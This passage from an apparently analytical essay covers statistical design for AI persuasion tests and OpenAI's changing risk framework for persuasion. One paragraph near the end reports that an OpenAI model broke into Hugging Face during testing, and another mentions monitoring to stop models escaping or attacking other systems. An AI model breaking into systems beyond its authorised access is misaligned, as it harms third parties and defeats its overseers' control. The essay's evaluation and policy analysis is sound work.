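Qiu offers a simpler remedy for developers who have earlier results. They can use those results to estimate the correlation within groups, then multiply the width of the new interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), the square root of the divisor used earlier for dependent cases. This brought the coverage of 95% intervals for models' average scores to between 93% and 98% on tests that drew many questions from few sources. A developer who runs the same persuasion test on each new model could do this without collecting extra data. But the correlation differs between models, so an estimate from one earlier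 model could be misleading.

An interval based on the t-distribution is usually adequate for the aggregate difference, even with twelve topics. Each topic's result is an average over hundreds of readers, so it is much closer to normally distributed than a win or loss.

### A design for a fixed budget

Suppose a developer can spend $30,000. If a professional article costs $250, 48 of them cost $12,000, and the model can write another 48 at almost no cost. The remaining $18,000 pays for 7,200 readers at $2.50 each, the price Hewitt and colleagues assumed for testing advertisements. That gives each article 75 readers, who report their opinion before and after reading.

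The developer still has to decide how many topics the articles should cover. The table uses assumed standard deviations of 1.5 points for the typical gap between model and professional across topics, and 1.4 points for the true effects of articles by the same side on the same topic. With one article per side, these give a τ of about 2.5 points.

| Topics | Articles per side on each topic | Margin of error (points) |
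|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 4.2 |
| 12 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 48 | 1 | 1.0 |

Every row costs the same and uses the same number of articles and readers. Covering 48 topics gives the most precise average, but with one article per side the developer couldn't tell whether the model was good at a topic or had just written one good article about it. Using 24 topics with two articles per side is probably the best of the four choices, because it loses very little precision and lets the developer tell the two apart.

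The developer can then analyse all the readers together in a *mixed model*, a regression that contains both fixed and random effects:

y = a + b·x + v + (d + u)·M + w + e

- y is a reader's opinion after reading, and x is the same person's opinion before.
- M is 1 if the language model wrote the article and 0 if a professional did.
- a and b are constants that describe how later opinions depend on earlier ones.
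- d is the aggregate difference, which is the main result.
- v allows later opinions to be higher on some topics than others, whoever wrote the article.
- u is how far the gap between model and professional on this topic is above or below d.
- w is how much more persuasive this article is than a typical one by the same side on the topic.
- e is whatever else affects the reader's answer.

The fixed effects are a, b and d. The statistical model treats the other four terms (v, u, w and e) as random draws and estimates how widely each varies. Suppose d is −1 and u for immigration is +3. A typical article by the language model is then 2 points ahead of a typical professional one on immigration, but an article by the language model with a w of −4 is 2 points behind. The analysis also applies shrinkage to the estimates for individual topics and articles, so the developer doesn't have to do it separately.

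If each person reads articles on several topics, the equation needs another random effect for each person, because someone who is easy to persuade on one topic may be easy to persuade on the next. Hackenburg and colleagues included such a term because many of their participants took part more than once.

If a model were equal to the professionals, a test with 24 topics and two articles per side would have a better than 90% chance of producing an interval that ruled out a lead of 2 points or more. That would support "not more persuasive" much more strongly than a non-significant difference would. But the same test would detect a true 1-point difference only about 40% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 60 topics and 18,000 readers.

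## Can such a result place a model in a risk level?

Three wins in twelve can't show whether a model belonged in OpenAI's medium risk level, which was for models about as persuasive as typical human writing. A count of wins doesn't measure how close the two are, but the aggregate difference in persuasiveness does if the test is large enough.

### What "comparable" requires

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI defined medium risk as "comparable persuasive effectiveness" to content such as a reputable op-ed. A model that only ties with op-eds meets this definition, so the finding that GPT-4o was not more persuasive in aggregate does not count against a medium rating. Deciding the rating requires a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the model falls short of op-eds by more than a tolerable amount.

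Suppose professional articles move readers by 5 points, and the developer decides in advance that a model less than 1 point behind is comparable. The model must then achieve more than 80% of the human effect. It passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the aggregate difference (model minus human) lies above −1 point.

In the twelve-topic example, with 300 readers per article, the standard error of the aggregate difference is 0.59 points and the interval extends 1.15 points either way:

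| Measured difference (model minus human) | 95% interval | More persuasive than the professionals? | Less than 1 point behind them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | 0.8 to 3.2 | Yes | Yes |
| +0.5 | −0.7 to 1.7 | Not shown | Yes |
| 0.0 | −1.15 to 1.15 | Not shown | Not shown |
| −1.4 | −2.6 to −0.2 | No, significantly less | Not shown |
| −2.5 | −3.7 to −1.3 | No, significantly less | No |

Even an exact tie does not show that the model is comparable, because the interval includes deficits of more than 1 point. A model as persuasive as the professionals would pass only about 40% of the time.

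The developer could raise that to 80% with about 820 readers per article. Asking readers for their opinion both before and after they read would be much cheaper. If that cuts the standard deviation from 25 points to 15, as assumed earlier, the original 300 readers are enough.

These figures apply only to the twelve topics in the test. For political writing in general, a spread of 2.5 points between topics makes the margin of error at least 1.6 points, so a tie on twelve topics could never pass.

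The developer also has to decide in advance how strict the test will be. A 90% interval, which some researchers use for this purpose, would extend only 0.97 points either way, and the same tie would narrowly pass.

The developer could base the margin on OpenAI's benchmarks for the two levels, which are a low-quality article for low and an op-ed for medium. If low-quality articles move readers by 3 points and op-eds by 5, the midpoint is 4, so the margin would be 1 point. To measure the effect of low-quality articles, the developer would need a third group of participants who read them. OpenAI's description of the GPT-4o test mentions no such group.

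OpenAI combined GPT-4o's chats with its articles, which makes the comparison unfair as a test of writing skill. This is less of a problem for the risk rating, because the comparison is still relevant to what someone could do with the model. The definition of medium covers "potentially interactive" content, so a chatbot that matches an op-ed qualifies even if much of its persuasive effect comes from the conversation.

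### Which grade should an inconclusive test get?

In a non-inferiority drug trial, the manufacturer must prove that a new drug is good enough, and if it can't, doctors can keep using the old one. Using the same rule in a safety test would be a mistake. If a developer rated a model low risk whenever it had not proved the model's text comparable to human-written articles in persuasiveness, it could get that rating by running a smaller test.

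A cautious developer would instead rate the model low only if the whole interval lies below −1. In the example, the model would have to score at least 2.15 points below the professionals. Any result between 2.15 points behind and about 0.15 points ahead is inconclusive, and the developer should say beforehand which grade such a result will receive.

OpenAI has since adopted a similar principle for other dangers. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, explains that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. If OpenAI had applied the same principle to GPT-4o's persuasiveness, an inconclusive aggregate result would have been enough for a medium rating, with or without the three wins. "Borderline medium" would be a fair description of such a result, but nobody outside OpenAI can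 check this without the aggregate figures.

### How would a rule based on wins behave?

OpenAI has not published the rule it used for GPT-4o. To see how a counting rule would work, suppose a developer rates a model medium if it wins at least three cases out of twelve. The table shows how often this would happen in the twelve-topic test, if the cases are independent and the true difference is the same on every topic:

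| True difference (points) | True win rate | Rated medium if any lead counts | Rated medium if only significant leads count |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.6 | 10% | 11% | Almost never |
| −1.4 | 25% | 61% | Almost never |
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 0.3% |
| +2.0 | 84% | Over 99.9% | 31% |

If any lead counts, the rule almost always catches a model that equals the professionals. It also catches most models that are 1.4 points behind, which is outside the 1-point margin. If only significant leads count, the rule nearly always gives a low rating to a model that equals the professionals, although it clearly fits the definition of medium. About two times in three, the rule would even miss a model that is 2 points ahead on every topic.

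The number of readers also affects the rating. Under the "any lead" version, a model that is 1.4 points behind would get a medium rating 87% of the time with 75 readers per article, but only 8% of the time with 1,200. For this model, having more readers makes a false medium rating less likely.

But more readers can also make the rule miss models that are comparable. A model that is half a point behind on every topic is well within the margin, but with 4,800 readers per article it would get three wins only about 31% of the time, because chance would seldom reverse even this small deficit. With the same data, the model would pass the non-inferiority test about 92% of the time.

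### The case for a cautious rating

OpenAI's framework gives some support for rating GPT-4o medium based on a few wins. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it wanted to test for the "worst case" it knew of. It planned to use prompts tailored to each danger and versions of the model that were trained for the particular misuse and had no safeguards. An average over ordinary articles could hide what a determined propagandist would get from the model.

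The framework's mock scorecard is also cautious. It has nine entries for persuasion, including tests of whether the model can raise charitable donations, get people to install a browser extension, or trick employees with a phishing email. The imaginary model has a significant advantage over humans in only two of them, political articles and long conversations, and still rates medium.

A cautious developer can also argue that the two possible mistakes are not equally harmful. If wrongly rating a model low does nine times as much harm as wrongly rating it medium, medium is the better choice whenever there is more than a one-in-ten chance that the model belongs there. A medium rating did not block a release, so a mistaken one did OpenAI little harm beyond some bad press.

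These are good arguments for caution, but they give less support to counting wins. Testing the worst case means working hard to make the model persuasive and then measuring the result. Selecting the topics where an ordinary version of the model scored highest can't replace that test unless the wins recur in a retest.

The argument about the consequences of a wrong rating also has a gap, because if OpenAI could release both low-rated and medium-rated models, a false low rating did not affect release either. A medium rating could still have been useful as an early warning. The 2023 framework said that grading the danger would help OpenAI get ahead of escalating threats and tailor its safeguards. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) abolished the low and medium levels, explaining that they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work".

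The difference in consequences was much larger at the boundary between medium and high. The 2023 framework describes a hypothetical model rated high for persuasion. OpenAI would have had to withhold this model until safeguards reduced the risk to medium, and protect it against theft, probably by foreign disinformation groups among others. Wrongly rating it medium could have led OpenAI to release a dangerous model. However, a high rating meant that a model was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and it is hard to see how a developer could recruit a sample of such people for a comparison.

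### The case for a strict rating

A rating is useful only if it changes what people should believe about the model. Under the "any lead" rule, a model equal to the professionals has a 98% chance of being rated medium, and a model 1.4 points behind them has a 61% chance. A medium rating is therefore only 1.6 times as likely for the equal model as for the weaker one. A low rating is much more informative because it is about 20 times as likely for the weaker model.

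The rule works badly for tracking progress, although we would expect this behavior from a cautious rule, and it might be acceptable if the rating served only as a warning. If a developer tested two successive models, both truly 1.4 points behind the professionals, they would receive different ratings about 48% of the time, and readers might think that the danger had grown or shrunk. If a model improved from level with the professionals to 2 points ahead, both versions would almost certainly be rated medium, and the ratings would not show the improvement.

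Frequent false alarms could also lead researchers to ignore a medium rating that reflects a real change, because they have learned that such ratings often come from noise.

The strict reading seems right about wins, and the cautious reading about inconclusive results. A developer can combine them by basing the rating on the aggregate difference, giving inconclusive results the higher rating, and publishing the interval so that readers can see whether the rating reflects strong evidence or a small test. Unlike a count of wins, this approach would also show progress from one model to the next.

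### What does pre-registering a threshold fix?

Pre-registration prevents a developer from choosing the rule after seeing the results. Suppose GPT-4o had tied with the professionals overall and won three cases. Without a rule written beforehand, someone could have cited the tie to justify a low rating or the three wins to justify a medium one.

OpenAI's statement that it pre-registered its thresholds is therefore reassuring if we trust the company. But pre-registration doesn't make a threshold sensible, and outsiders can't judge one they haven't seen. A developer can pre-register the rule "three significant wins", follow it perfectly, and still miss most models that are 2 points ahead.

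Even a published threshold may not determine the rating. The 2025 framework describes "indicative thresholds", levels of performance that OpenAI chooses in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous capability. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the rest of the evidence, including how sound the tests were. This is reasonable, since a rigid rule could force a bad decision after a faulty experiment, but it means a developer should publish both the threshold and its reasons for any departure from it.

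It's hard to think of a good reason to keep a threshold such as "within 1 point of a professional article" secret, though there may be good reasons to withhold other test details, for example if they would help someone build a weapon. If OpenAI had a reason, it could have shown the plan to an outside auditor. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised independent audits of the scorecard tests, at intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group or when OpenAI's leadership or board asked for one.

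### Why did OpenAI stop grading persuasion?

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It also dropped the low and medium levels and kept only high and critical, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. The framework therefore no longer has a category or a level for a new result like GPT-4o's.

OpenAI's main reason for removing persuasion was that the framework now covers only severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2023 version had a similar definition and still included persuasion.

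The larger change was a list of five criteria for including a risk, set out in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already achievable with older tools), and "instantaneous or irremediable" (the harm happens at once or can't be undone). OpenAI states that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria but doesn't specify which ones it fails.

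OpenAI also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions at the level of society. It pointed to its work on technical standards and state laws for tracing where AI-generated content comes from. For its own products, it would rely on three things:

- the Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, which it said prohibit using its products to manipulate political views
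- a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying
- investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

In 2023 OpenAI counted deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access) as part of persuasion. The 2025 version lists social engineering under a model's ability to act alone for long periods, and deception under its ability to undermine safeguards. Both abilities are areas for further research, and neither concerns the effect of political articles on voters.

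Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, an article for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, argued that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for particular groups, such as children or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies giving a risk less priority just as their systems come closer to posing it.

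An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion, because it is hard to test for before release and less clearly defined than the danger of a chemical attack.

He has a point about testing. OpenAI's criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. The 2026 chat experiments show that researchers can measure a 5-point change on a survey, but nobody knows how many such changes would add up to a catastrophe. Persuasion tests also need thousands of human participants. OpenAI wanted automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, although it didn't give this as a reason for dropping persuasion.

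The most detailed criticism came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that society should help deal with moderately persuasive models, but doesn't think it could respond to one that can convince almost anyone of almost anything, which was roughly OpenAI's old critical level. He suspects persuasion failed the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, and objects that it might be impossible to reverse because the people who would have to reverse it have been persuaded not to.

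This objection is weak for a model like GPT-4o, whose articles did not outperform professional writing overall, though it is strong for an extremely persuasive model. It is still a good reason to keep measuring. Mowshowitz argues that a preparedness framework should track risks long before they become serious, and that the low and medium levels helped people think about how close a model was to danger. OpenAI could have dropped the medium rating and still published the measured effects for each new model.

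### Did the 2026 changes bring it back?

OpenAI announced another revision on 18 August 2026. According to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026), the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The immediate causes were the hacking abilities of a new model, Astra, and another OpenAI model's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) likewise reports that OpenAI thought the old document no longer fitted its systems. Neither article mentions persuasion among the reasons or the changes.

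As of November 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its framework that restores persuasion. When OpenAI gave Astra a critical rating for cybersecurity on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes stronger monitoring and isolation of models during training to protect against models escaping or attacking other systems.

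OpenAI has also revised the Model Spec, one of the places it moved persuasion to. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October 2026 version has five core values, including honesty and human agency, and that models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully follow this version. A rule about how a model should behave also doesn't measure how persuasive the model would be if someone got around the rule.

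### Harmful manipulation at Google and in the EU

Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added a level for harmful manipulation to its safety rules, the *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

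A win rate against professional articles would be only indirect evidence that a model had reached Google's level, because this definition doesn't use a human writer as its baseline. A model could beat every columnist in a test and remain below the level if the effects were small or the stakes low. It could also reach the level without beating the best human persuaders, if it talked to enough people to cause severe harm.

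The European Union also addresses manipulation in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried about the latest draft, which had made previously mandatory testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final code, published that July, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess.

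OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary of how it follows the code. It describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. It sets out three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and for loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

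Monitoring can reveal that a propagandist is using ChatGPT, which no survey experiment can do. But it detects a campaign only after it has begun, and doesn't show how many people it has persuaded. The mock scorecard from 2023 listed monitored misuse alongside the tests of articles and conversations.
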